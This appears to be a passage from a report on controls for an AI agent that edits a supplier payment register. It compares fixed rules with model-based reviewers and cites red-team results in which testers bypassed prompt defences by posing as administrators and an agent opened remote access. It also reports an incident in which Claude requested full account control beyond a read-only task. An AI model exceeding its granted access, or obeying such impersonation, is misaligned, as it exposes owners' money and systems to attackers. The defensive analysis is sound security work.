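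Claude Code users seem to look harder at some questions than others. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for permission, though rejecting a plan may just mean that the user wanted something different. People approving account changes in the register are more likely to look closely, because fewer than one change a day needs approval and each one is a decision about where money will go.

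### The rules for the register

The write service could apply the following rules to the supplier register. The limits are examples, and each company would have to choose its own.

| Proposed change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Delivery address | The policy engine allows it, and the format is valid |
| Phone number | An employee approves it. The new number can't confirm an account for 60 days |
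| New supplier | An employee finds a phone number independently of the invoice and confirms the account |
| Account number | All seven steps below |
| Anything else, including deletions and exports | The write service refuses |

For a change of account number:

1. The policy engine confirms that the Writer may propose this change for this user and this supplier.
2. Code checks that the new number has the right format and belongs to no other supplier.
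3. Code checks that the number to be replaced is still the one on file.
4. An employee phones the supplier. Her form displays a phone number from the register that is at least 60 days old, and doesn't show the proposed account. She types in the account number she hears, and code compares the two.
5. A second employee sees both account numbers, the source document, the record of the call and the next payment due, then approves or refuses.
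6. The write service notifies the supplier's existing contact and holds payments for three working days.
7. If five account changes have already taken effect that day, the service holds the change and alerts an employee.

The approval in step 5 should produce a signed token valid only for changing supplier 3107's number from 48772086 to 29694417. If an agent alters the number afterwards, the token no longer matches. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend checking again if the details of an action change after review.

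The forged Halden Paper invoice would pass the first three steps but fail the fourth, when Halden Paper's staff gave their real account number. The form also prevents the mistake described earlier, in which the employee phoned the number on the fake page. The rules would still fail if the fraudster worked at Halden Paper and answered its phone, unless somebody else there read the notice.

### Can a model be the control?

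The rules above never let a language model approve a change. Security specialists disagree about whether that should be a general principle.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write in their guide, "The model is never the control," as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They consider refusing tool calls by default the most important pattern for securing agents, because it works even when the model misbehaves. They also want backups kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, which might have saved PocketOS's data.

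Some of the best evidence for their position comes from NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which summarises six months of tests by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Developers had often relied on a prompt that told the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers regularly got past these defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. Judges also tended to accept routine programming commands, such as installing a package, although these can run an attacker's code. Strict network rules, by contrast, slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. These findings come from skilled testers' experience rather than a controlled comparison.

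Software by Hossain and colleagues records which data went into each file and compares a proposed action with the user's written restrictions, without making any model calls of its own. When it could block actions, the number of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

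OpenAI and Anthropic defend the use of model judgment where nobody can write the rules in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's reviewer gives up some predictability so that it can consider what the user wants. In synthetic tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. It also stopped 99.3% of injected attempts to run code, steal secrets or upload files, but this rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included deleting and tampering with data. The paper says that most of those misses weren't serious, but the register has to prevent data tampering.

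In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request. A rule that allowed Claude to assign roles would have permitted either role.

People also write rules that allow too much. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. Anthropic found similar rules among its customers. Anthropic also says that isolating an agent is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because every new capability needs configuring. Users may turn off strict controls if they are too much trouble.

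But a model that judges intent can be misled about it. *Ajar* (2026) tested the permissions that several defences leave open. Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call it was given when the instruction for the call was in the user's own message. That may be reasonable for a programmer's own project, but a fraudster could phone the finance manager and persuade her to type 29694417 into the register herself. A model could allow the change because she explicitly requested it, whereas the write service would still require a call to Halden Paper. *Ajar* also warns that an attack success rate records only whether the attacker's own call got through, so neither side's figures show what else a defence would have allowed.

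Both sides have products to sell, and their positions are closer than their slogans suggest. NVIDIA calls fixed rules the first line of defence, which implies that there can be others. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the reviewer is not a guarantee and should be used alongside isolation and company policy. The two sides still disagree about what to do with an action that no rule covers. A coding agent runs so many kinds of command that refusing every unfamiliar one would make it nearly useless, so it may be better to have a model judge those commands than a tired user.

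The register has only a few kinds of write, and the company can list them all, so rules should decide which changes go through. A model may put a change on hold but never release one. For example, it might hold a change because an invoice's wording differs from Halden Paper's usual style. The company would still have to count the false alarms, since a model that flags changes as readily as Safin and colleagues' Validator could hold up half of the genuine ones.
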